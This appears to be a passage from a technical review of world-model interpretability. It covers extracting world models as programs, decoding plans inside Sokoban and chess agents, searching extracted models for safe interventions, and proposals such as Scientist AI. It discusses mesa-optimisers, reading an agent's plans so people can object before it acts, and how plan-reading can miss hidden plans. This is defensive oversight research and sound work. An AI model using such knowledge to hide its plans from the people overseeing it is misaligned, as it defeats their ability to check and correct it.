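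3. Look for a grid in the latent states. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network is probably storing whole numbers.
4. Write the transition as a table of whole numbers, find the shortest formula that reproduces it, and put the formula in a loop.

The second step makes the code much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the code produced without this step contained constants such as 483 and −187 and mixed several variables in every line. With this step, the code stored the last five numbers and added them.

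MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from extraction, not training. The networks were tiny, with a latent state of one number for 16 tasks and 81 numbers for the largest. The tasks closest to world models were the four based on Newton's laws, and MIPS succeeded on three of them. The method failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the table, or when the network stored a continuous quantity that doesn't lie on a grid.

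GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the same tasks when given only input-output examples. Current language models would probably do better, but a program written from examples describes the task and may work quite differently from the network.

Structure written as a program can sometimes be proved correct. The code for adding binary numbers kept one variable for the current digit and one for the carry. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than those in the tests.

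Language models are far too large for this approach, so more recent work translates one component at a time. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied attention heads, which produce a language model's attention patterns. They recorded where each head attends, gave a summary to another language model and asked it for a Python function that reproduces the pattern. They scored the function by

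Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the head's real attention weights and Â the program's. If a head puts 0.8 on the first word and 0.2 on the previous one, and the program puts everything on the first, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

All 1,664 programs together cost about $150. The best program for each head scored 69% on average for GPT-2 in the main text but 61% in the appendix, with a similar gap for TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues replaced up to 30–40% of the heads with programs without much loss on question answering. But they began with the heads that were easiest to imitate, many of which mainly attend to the first word. Deleting those heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Replacement was better than deletion only after that. The programs also reproduce only where a head attends, while the network still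 computes what the head copies and runs all the other layers, so they are far from expressing the language model's knowledge as a written world model.

### Learning a readable model from the start

Since extraction is this hard, some researchers skip the opaque network and have a language model write the world model as code. In PoE-World (2025), Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues have a language model write many short programs, each predicting one aspect of what happens next, and combine them by

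p(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^wᵢ

The weights wᵢ are fitted to the observed data. If two programs with weight 1 give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 that a ball moves left, the products are 0.48 for left and 0.08 for right, which normalize to a combined probability of 0.86 for left. A program that predicts badly gets a weight near zero, and people can delete it. The method learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from very little play, though its input was a list of objects rather than the raw screen. OneLife, from later in 2025, adds a condition to each rule so that only rules relevant to the current situation affect the forecast.

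*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does the same for board and card games. A language model turns the written rules and some example games into Python functions for legal moves, transitions and the end of the game, and an ordinary search program uses these functions to plan. The method was tested on ten games, four of them new, and in nine it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. People had already written down the rules of these games, which is rarely true of systems such as rivers or economies.

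Jordan Peper and colleagues propose a compromise in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025). They keep the neural network but give parts of its latent state physical meanings, such as position and velocity, and train those parts with whatever measurements are available, exact or approximate. A researcher can then read the velocity without a probe. But the labels only describe what those parts are meant to represent, and the network may store other information in the same numbers, so the editing tests are still necessary.

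None of these methods shows what an existing network has learned. If the network has learned something that the engineers don't know and the language model hasn't learned, that information won't appear in the code.

### Ruthenis's agenda for a standalone model

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) aims for the most ambitious version, a symbolic model of the whole world with no agent attached. Understanding this model should be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but requires no new philosophy.

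The proposed route is compression. The shortest complete description of a large and varied body of data would state each shared regularity only once, at the highest level where it applies. Ruthenis expects those regularities to be the concepts people use, following the natural abstraction hypothesis. To keep the result readable, the process would measure length in a language such as Python. A neural network would then be a long description, because every weight counts towards the length. Even if the best concepts are alien to us, the shortest way to define them should still be to build them up from Python in small steps.

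The agenda divides the work into three problems:

- Abstraction-learning means finding the high-level variable that a set of low-level ones share, such as the cell that a collection of molecules forms. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed and the problem highly tractable.
- "Truesight" means recognising a known abstraction when it turns up in different low-level variables, as when a glider in Conway's Game of Life moves across the grid. Ruthenis reports a solid conceptual understanding but no formal statement yet.
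- Dataset assembly means cutting raw data into sets of examples that share one structure. It is needed because abstraction-learning requires many examples of the same thing, and recognising the same thing requires abstractions. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas here.

Ruthenis responds to two expected objections. The first is that advanced world models are inherently messy. Ruthenis replies that people can understand their own world models. This is suggestive, but people can't explain much of what they know about recognising a face or riding a bicycle, and Ruthenis concedes that parts of a human model may be accessible only through intuition. The second objection is that symbolic methods have always failed. Ruthenis replies that they failed as ways of learning, whereas the agenda requires only that the output be symbolic. That seems right, but it leaves the learning process unspecified.

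The argument about computation is weaker. Ruthenis notes that translating between two programming languages adds only a fixed amount to a program's length, and infers that readability would add only a fixed amount of computation. But a bound on length doesn't limit the time needed to find the program, and no general procedure can find the shortest one. Very short programs are also often cryptic, which Ruthenis expects practical work to fix. A compressor given only the operators' logbook would be no more likely than a network to get the effect of the gate right.

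### Why the smallest model may be unreadable

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines the link between compactness and readability. Its aim is to find efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents. An agent can't distinguish two worlds that give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions, so a designer may choose any world model that produces those probabilities. A model that stores the whole history always works, but its memory grows without limit. Rosas and colleagues show that no single choice is best in every respect.

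A small example shows how the smallest model can stop making sense. Suppose a box contains two lamps under separate covers. Pressing a button sets each lamp on or off at random and prints the result. Lifting a cover shows one lamp and then switches both off. The box has four states (both off, only A on, only B on, both on), and each gives different forecasts, so no two can merge. But the forecasts for "both on" equal those for "only A" plus those for "only B" minus those for "both off":

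- lamp A lit: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1
- lamp B lit: 0 + 1 − 0 = 1

A model that allows negative weights therefore needs only three states to forecast everything correctly. But it would represent a box with both lamps on as being in the state "both off" with probability −1, which nobody can picture or check against a real box.

For readability, Rosas and colleagues consider models whose state an agent could work out from its own record of actions and outcomes. They prove that all such models reduce to one canonical model, the ε-transducer, which treats two histories as the same state exactly when they lead to the same forecasts. The ε-transducer captures everything an agent could learn about its world, but it can be very large, and it has infinitely many states for a process like the one whose belief states form a fractal. A model must meet further conditions before it can be run backwards from a disaster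 to its causes, and some models don't meet them.

These results are about the number of states, not lines of Python, so they don't refute Ruthenis. But they are a good reason not to choose an extracted model by size alone. It may be worth keeping a compact version for search and a readable one for people, and checking that their predictions agree.

### Scoring a written-out model

Suppose the network has learned the true rule, L = 6 + U − G, and someone who has seen only its forecasts for recorded days writes this program:

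level = 5 + U if U is below 4, and 7 if U is 4

The program does not include the gate. It still matches the network on every recorded day, including days held back for testing, because the operators follow a rule that sets the gate according to the inflow. But with an inflow of 2 and the gate set to 3, the network forecasts 5 metres and the program gives 7.

Agreement on held-out rollouts is only a first check. The tester should also run the program and the network from the same new states with the same actions and report the difference at each step. If the two have a 1% chance of diverging at each step and never recover, they will still match after 50 steps in only about 60% of runs.

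Testing whether the extracted structure and the world model agree under intervention requires separate runs. The tester sets a variable to the same value in both, using an interchange intervention for anything inside the network, and compares what follows. The tester should include combinations of values that never occurred in the data and score them separately. In the example, the program would immediately fail on most of these combinations.

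Length matters because a table of every past answer would agree perfectly and explain nothing. One way to combine length with accuracy is to add the bits needed for the program to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 forecasts with eight possible values each. A correction takes about 10 bits to identify the forecast and 3 for the right value:

| Description | Program | Corrections | Total |
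|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 3,000 bits | none | 3,000 |
| Short program, 50 mistakes | 200 bits | 650 bits | 850 |
| Longer program, 5 mistakes | 600 bits | 65 bits | 665 |

The longer program has the lower total here. A low total doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the program, as the lamp example shows, so it is worth asking people who didn't write it to predict its output on a few new cases.

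For continuous forecasts, the share of behaviour left unexplained is

(mean squared difference between program and network) / (variance of the network's forecasts)

If the squared difference between the program's forecasts and the network's averages 0.1, and the network's forecasts have a variance of 2, the program leaves 5% of that variance unexplained. This average can hide a complete failure in one kind of situation, such as floods, so the tester should also report the result for each kind separately. The report should also list any part of the computation that still runs inside the network. A planner can then use the program where it matches the network and pass other cases to the network or to a person.

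## Reading the plans an agent has already formed

A planner still has to search a written-out model for a good course of action. If the network is an agent, it may have already done some of that search. An agent trained to keep a town dry might hold in its latent state something like "open gate 4 tomorrow, then gate 7", along with traces of another route that it dropped because gate 7 would have overflowed. Reading those plans would show people which routes the network had considered and let them object before it acted. The routes would all lead to the agent's own goal, so someone who wants a different outcome has to replace that goal or search the model separately.

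Plans are easy to find in some agents, such as MuZero, which runs a hand-written search program on its learned transition model. Anyone can print the action sequences that the program tried. A model-free agent has only a network that turns observations into actions, with no explicit transition model or search program, so any plan it forms is somewhere in the network's activations.

### What counts as planning

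*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) treats a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. It counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent with good habits can act well without doing any of this. An agent could also form a plan in one layer and then choose its action for other reasons, so finding a plan doesn't show that it influences what the agent does. To test that, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the agent acts differently.

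They tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a network with three layers of memory that runs all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. After 250 million steps of training on rewards alone, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

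The agent's behaviour already suggested planning. In one set of levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor, which stops the agent from reaching another box inside. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed to stand still for three steps first when it had length 14. A search along the corridor would also need more time as the corridor gets longer, but the result doesn't show what the plan is or where the network stores it.

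### Finding the plan on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts, each defined for a single square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled every square afterwards. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. A baseline probe received only the contents of the same square on the board.

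The agent never pushes a box off most squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), computed for each of the five possible answers and averaged. These are the averages for the last layer:

| Concept | Board, 1 square | Agent, 1 square | Board, 3×3 squares | Agent, 3×3 squares |
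|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to the probe's input helped the baseline a lot and the agent's probe only a little, which suggests that the agent stores each arrow at the square it belongs to. However, the baseline is weak because its input covers at most nine squares, while the agent's numbers for a single square can depend on the whole board. An untrained copy of the network would be a fairer comparison, because it also mixes information from different squares.

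The researchers also tested whether the agent stores a list of timed actions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes for these actions had 64 times as many parameters, but did only slightly better than a baseline that saw the whole board. The plan is therefore more like a map covered in arrows than a list of moves. It shows where each box will go, but not which box the agent will move first.

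### How the plans develop

Decoding the map at every tick shows how the agent builds its plan. Arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, along several routes at once, until they meet. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the only way to reach the box's other side. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. The maps also improved on average when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks.

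When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples shown and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. If so, a decoded plan could be out of date even though the agent is still following it.

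These examples are good evidence that the agent revises its plans, but weaker evidence of how it evaluates them. The levels were designed by hand to make the plans easy to see, and a disappearing arrow doesn't show why the agent dropped the route.

### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They tried to make it take the long one as follows:

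1. At each square on the short route, add the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's stored numbers, and repeat this at every step.
2. At the start of the long route, add the vector for the direction that leads along it, until the agent has set off that way.
3. Count a success only if the agent then solves the whole level by the long route.

Unlike Alam's edits to VideoMAE, which were scored by the probe that supplied them, these edits are judged by what the agent does over a whole level. These are the success rates on 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar length as a control:

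| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random control vectors often worked too, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. Their results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. The evidence is therefore strong for the agent's path and for the box's route in layer 3, but only moderate for the box's route in layer 1.

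A second experiment is harder to explain as disruption. The researchers built 200 levels like the ones with corridors, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding the correct arrow at the mouth of the corridor, or at the box in front of it, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Disturbing an agent at random is much less likely to make it solve a puzzle than to make it take a worse route.

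### The mechanism behind the arrows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design, trained for eight times as long, and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. On a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carried parts of the plan, 16 held the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 had no clear meaning. Many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to align them before reading them.

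Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. Using a single arrow per square, as the earlier study did, would leave out the second push.

Because the plan sits in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the planning procedure from the weights connecting them:

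1. Filters on the picture of the board start short segments of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Further filters copy a segment one square onward in its own direction, or more weakly around a corner. Some work forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along the route, erase its last few steps and let another route grow.
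4. Where two routes compete at a square, each suppresses the other until one is left.

The last step can settle a near tie. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.55 and "right" has 0.50, and each round multiplies each direction's strength by 1.5 and then subtracts half of the other's previous strength. The gap doubles every round, growing from 0.05 to 0.8 after four rounds. "Down" is then at 0.925 and "right" at 0.125.

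The filters in step 2 are also part of a world model. A filter that turns "pushed right from here" into activity one square to the right represents what a push does. The agent learned this part of the transition function from rewards alone, and the researchers could read it directly from the weights.

To test the account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the 59 plan channels carried over from the previous step. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Edits to the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the probes,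 which also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

To test backtracking, they made the negative numbers at obstacles positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses. With this change, the network planned a route through a wall in one level.

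The mechanism also shows what the agent prefers, which seems to be whichever route connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Short routes normally connect first, so the agent usually takes the shortest one. Someone who had only watched it play might wrongly conclude that it compares lengths, especially since its training reward included a small penalty for every step.

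They present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger's version of microscope AI is supposed to rule out this kind of inner optimisation. The example is small, but a model-free design clearly doesn't guarantee that an agent does no internal search.

The account doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box halfway, push another and return to the first. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and filters in four more networks trained from different starting weights, but all had the same design and played the same game.

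### Looking ahead in chess

The earliest of these results on a strong game-playing network came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. They removed the engine's search program, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers again know where to look for information about a given square.

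The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. They made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, then patched activations from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the largest drop from patching any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

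They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in its attention pattern to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly predicted the best third move 92% of the time.

So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The study provides less evidence about whether the network compares alternatives, and the puzzles were selected to make look-ahead likely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

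*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move clearly mattered in some patterns of play but barely in others, and probes for the seventh did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see whether the network considers more than one line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other line, which a probe trained only on the best line would have missed.

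A network can also look ahead correctly but not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overridden. The paper's full title attributes the errors to learned priors that override look-ahead. In such cases, a decoded line of play could be one that the network did compute and still fail to predict its next move.

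### Planning a rhyme

The best-known example from a language model is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study that used attribution graphs. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began writing the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end the line with "habit", and adding a feature for "green" led it to end with "green".

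The edits changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so the chosen ending was guiding the whole line. Two candidate endings were also visible at once, which is useful when looking for alternatives. But the plan covers a single line of verse, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is much less capable than the models of 2026. The example shows that a language model can choose an ending and write towards it, but this is far from reading a plan that an agent carries out over hours.

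### How a plan could be missed

The Sokoban results are the most complete because plans are unusually easy to read in that game. The researchers had a good idea of which concepts to look for, and the network preserves the board's layout, so each concept has an obvious location. A network that controls reservoirs has no obvious location for what gate 4 will do on Thursday. Researchers would have to guess a concept, such as "which way this gate will next move, if at all", and search the whole latent state for it. If the probe failed, they could not easily tell whether the agent had no plan or had one that used different concepts.

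Another problem is that the labels come from what the agent eventually did, so a route that it considered and rejected never counts as a correct answer. Using the same probe to read rejected routes assumes that the network represents them the same way as the routes the agent takes. Even a perfectly decoded plan contains the agent's forecasts, which may be wrong. In the control tasks studied by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, the world models' errors were larger at high speeds, so a plan that depends on fast movement deserves extra suspicion.

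Several results would suggest that a reading had missed a plan, or part of one:

- The agent repeatedly reaches distant goals by steps that the decoded plan didn't contain.
- Extra thinking time improves the agent's choices while the decoded plan stays the same.
- Erasing or replacing the decoded plan has little effect on what the agent does over the following steps. (If it recovers after a few steps, it may simply have planned again.)
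- After someone blocks the decoded route, the agent switches to a good alternative at once, with no sign of a new search.
- With the decoded plan removed from the activations, a new probe can still predict the agent's distant actions better than a probe on the observation can.

It also helps to test a method for reading plans on cases where the alternatives are known. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes were visible in the channels at first, then one disappeared as the other took over. When they cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both routes remained visible. A method that showed only one route from the start would have failed this test and would be an unreliable way to list the options an agent had considered.

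## Searching the extracted model for ways to reach an outcome

An agent's plans are of little use to someone who wants a different outcome. That person can instead search the extracted model by trying many sequences of interventions on it and keeping those that lead to the outcome without doing anything forbidden.

### The search step by step

Suppose two reservoirs of equal area lie on a river above a town. The upper one stands at 8 metres and the lower one at 6. Each gate can release 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres of water a day, and whatever leaves the upper reservoir enters the lower one. Rain adds 1 metre a day to the upper reservoir with probability 0.8 and 2 metres with probability 0.2. The extracted model is

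upper′ = upper + rain − upper release

lower′ = lower + upper release − lower release

Engineers want the upper reservoir at 6 metres or below in three days. The search goes as follows:

1. State the outcome as a condition on extracted variables: upper ≤ 6 at the end of day 3.
2. State the forbidden effects in the same way, and when they apply. Here the lower reservoir must never exceed 8 metres, and the release towards the town must never exceed 2 metres a day.
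3. List the permitted interventions, meaning which variables people can set, to what values and when. Two gates with four settings over three days give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences.
4. For each sequence, replace the operators' usual rules with the chosen settings and run the equations forward under many possible patterns of rain.
5. Discard every sequence that breaks a forbidden condition in more than an agreed share of the runs.
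6. Return several of the remaining routes, each with its causal chain and its uncertainty.

Three of the routes that survive are:

| Upper gate | Lower gate | Lower reservoir, day by day | Chance that the upper one reaches 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 8, 8 | 51% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 7, 7, 8 | 90% |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 7, 7, 7 | 99% |

The last route is the most likely to reach the outcome, but it sends the maximum allowed amount of water past the town on all three days. A program that returned only the highest-scoring route would not show this tradeoff. Returning the ten highest-scoring routes might not help much either, because they could differ by only one gate setting on one day. It is better to require each new route to differ from the earlier ones in several interventions, or to work through a different arrow.

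In the causal chain for these routes, opening the upper gate lowers the upper reservoir and raises the lower one, and opening the lower gate lowers that reservoir and raises the river at the town. The program should print next to each arrow whether that arrow came from the network or a trial and whether the records cover the proposed setting, because one badly supported arrow is enough to make a route unreliable.

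Stating the conditions on extracted variables guards against plans that change a sensor's reading without changing what it is meant to measure. If the engineers had asked for a gauge reading of 6 or less, lifting the gauge out of the water would have met the condition. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives this as a main reason to extract a world model: people care about abstract things such as the water level, but without access to the model's variables they can specify only what the sensors should report.

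The search ignores any effect that nobody thought to forbid. The program should therefore also list every variable whose value would be different if the engineers did nothing. It can't list a variable that the extraction missed, such as one for the fish below the dam.

Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible. Ten gates with three settings each, changed daily for a week, give 3⁷⁰ sequences, or about 2.5 × 10³³. To reduce the number, the program can work backwards from the outcome along the arrows of the causal graph and drop any gate with no path to it. But it must keep gates that affect a variable involved in a forbidden outcome. In the example, the lower gate has no effect on the upper reservoir, yet it has to open or the lower reservoir will overflow.

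The cross-entropy method is a common choice for the gates that remain. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) used it for simulated driving in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. For each decision, their planner runs five rounds of sampling 500 action sequences, keeping the best 50, and sampling new ones near those. Trained planners can need far fewer rollouts. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports one that needs 9 per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competing method, and does at least as well on three tasks. But a trained planner is another network that nobody can interpret. When the model is a short program, rollouts take little compute, and a plain search is usually the better choice.

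### Forbidden effects that fade during a rollout

Often the network still computes part of the model, so the search has to use a probe to detect a forbidden effect in imagined latent states. A probe that works on states computed from real observations may not work on imagined ones.

Kwon and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator. They trained an obstacle probe together with a Dreamer-type world model, then tested the probe on 200 driving sequences, half of them with an obstacle. On states computed from the camera image, the probe had an AUC of 0.85, meaning it scored a state with an obstacle higher than one without in 85% of pairs (chance is 50%). The AUC fell to 0.79 after one imagined step and to 0.71 after fifteen.

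The planner avoided all 28 obstacles when it received their true coordinates and none when it didn't. Without the coordinates, it scored imagined states by how much they resembled expert driving and never used the probe's output to rule any out. The crashes therefore don't show how well a search would have done if it had rejected states where the probe detected an obstacle. Such a search would still have missed many obstacles or rejected many clear roads, because the probe's AUC was 0.71.

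The planner also had five copies of its prediction network, whose disagreement was supposed to show when a forecast was uncertain. That disagreement scored 0.52 as a detector of obstacles. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the copies had all lost information about the obstacles in the same way.

This result comes from one trained model. The probe was trained only on states with camera input, which may explain part of the decline, but the fall from step to step suggests that the transition loses information too. Anyone who plans this way should test the probe for each forbidden effect at every rollout depth, and stop the search at the depth where the probe stops working.

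### Other ways to use the model

Ruthenis describes three uses for a world model extracted from an AI: training a new policy on it, writing a search procedure over it by hand, and studying it directly as an oracle.

A fresh network can also be trained as a new policy inside the model's rollouts, which Zidan and colleagues treat as a standard alternative to searching at decision time. This appeals to Ruthenis because the new policy starts without any of the goals the original agent had formed. But the result is again a network whose reasons people can't read, and training gives it millions of chances to find errors in the model.

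A hand-written search chooses plans with a program that people can inspect, and Ruthenis expects it to give more control. But the model stops learning once it is extracted from its agent, so someone has to build a way to update it, or its forecasts will slowly go out of date.

As an oracle, the model would supply facts and forecasts, and people would do the planning. This is the safest of the three, but also the weakest because people can consider only a few plans. Ruthenis mentions a tempting special case in which the model contains knowledge about the agent's own mind, which people could use to interpret the rest of that mind. However, Ruthenis thinks an AI that advanced is probably not safe to study.

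*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes using the network's own search process instead of searching an extracted model. If that process is general and accepts a goal as input, researchers could find the network's internal concept of what people want and set it as the goal. This would remove the problem of an AI that learned the wrong goal in training. Wentworth doesn't consider the approach robust enough for a superintelligence, since people would still have to choose the goal correctly.

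The main objection in the discussion under the essay is about efficiency. A network can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so planning is mostly a matter of choosing which few to generate, and the network may do this by rules of thumb that suit only its old goal. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose tables of won endgames would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible.

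Wentworth answers that a search can produce its own heuristics. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide for any start and exit. He adds that people take on new tasks all the time. The commenters did not settle how specialised a capable network's search would be.

The Sokoban networks suggest that a learned search can be redirected to some new goals but not others. Their filters extend a route towards a target wherever it is on the board, so moving the apparent target would probably redirect the search. But the weights that start routes beside boxes and targets are specific to the game, and there is no way to enter a goal such as "keep this box in the corner". Even with a new goal, the search would still run inside the network, so people would have to read each plan with the methods of the previous section.

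### Keeping the world model apart from the agent

Some researchers would rather build a separate world model than extract one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed Scientist AI, in which a world model generates causal theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Neither part has goals or chooses actions. Bengio's team planned to fine-tune an existing model in the short term to estimate the worst that could follow from a request, and to train the system from scratch in the long term.

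For planning, such a system could do steps 4 and 5 of the search, with ordinary code proposing the sequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that this approach can turn the predictor into an agent if a program repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do to reach a goal and then does it. The search described here differs from such a program mostly because people decide whether to act on the result.

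*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the predictor's safety. The predictor learns from statements marked either as facts or as claims somebody made, so a human's goals enter as evidence to explain rather than goals to adopt. Its training never depends on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. A guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the answer.

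Their theorem states that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. The idea is that a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm, and nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover accidental, uncoordinated errors. This is a large gap for planning, because a search over thousands of plans will select the few whose danger the predictor happens to underestimate, even if its errors are uncoordinated.

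Scientist AI is still being built. The 2026 argument gives requirements for sorting facts from claims, but no finished algorithm for doing so. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, proposes experiments to test the assumptions and says that research on systems that act is under way. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and that the system was still being built in November 2026.

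Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, not just a probability, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model. An extracted model could serve as the world model if it were written precisely enough. For the two reservoirs, a computer could check all 4,096 sequences under every pattern of rain and prove which ones never break a condition.

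The proof would apply only to the model, so a landslide that the model leaves out could still raise the water. The 2024 paper proposes a research programme rather than a working system. Michaud and colleagues showed that the last step is possible for binary addition by giving a proof about an extracted program. Building a world model of a whole city that deserved the same trust would be much harder.

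### How search finds the model's errors

Suppose 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and a model's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9. Engineers who search more plans will therefore tend to find one that looks better, even though all the plans are worthless.

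Plans differ in true value, so a longer search usually finds a somewhat better plan, even though the winner's score is inflated. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, about half of the winner's score is real. The winner of 100 plans then scores about 3.5 and has a true value of 1.8, and the winner of 10,000 scores 5.4 and has a true value of 2.7.

This stops being true when the model has rare, large errors. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 triggers a flaw that makes the model predict a value of 10, while such plans are really worth 0 on average:

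| Plans searched | Chance of including a flawed estimate | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The larger search does worse because it almost always finds the flaw. A model could pass every test on typical plans and still fail this way, since 999 plans in 1,000 don't reveal the flaw.

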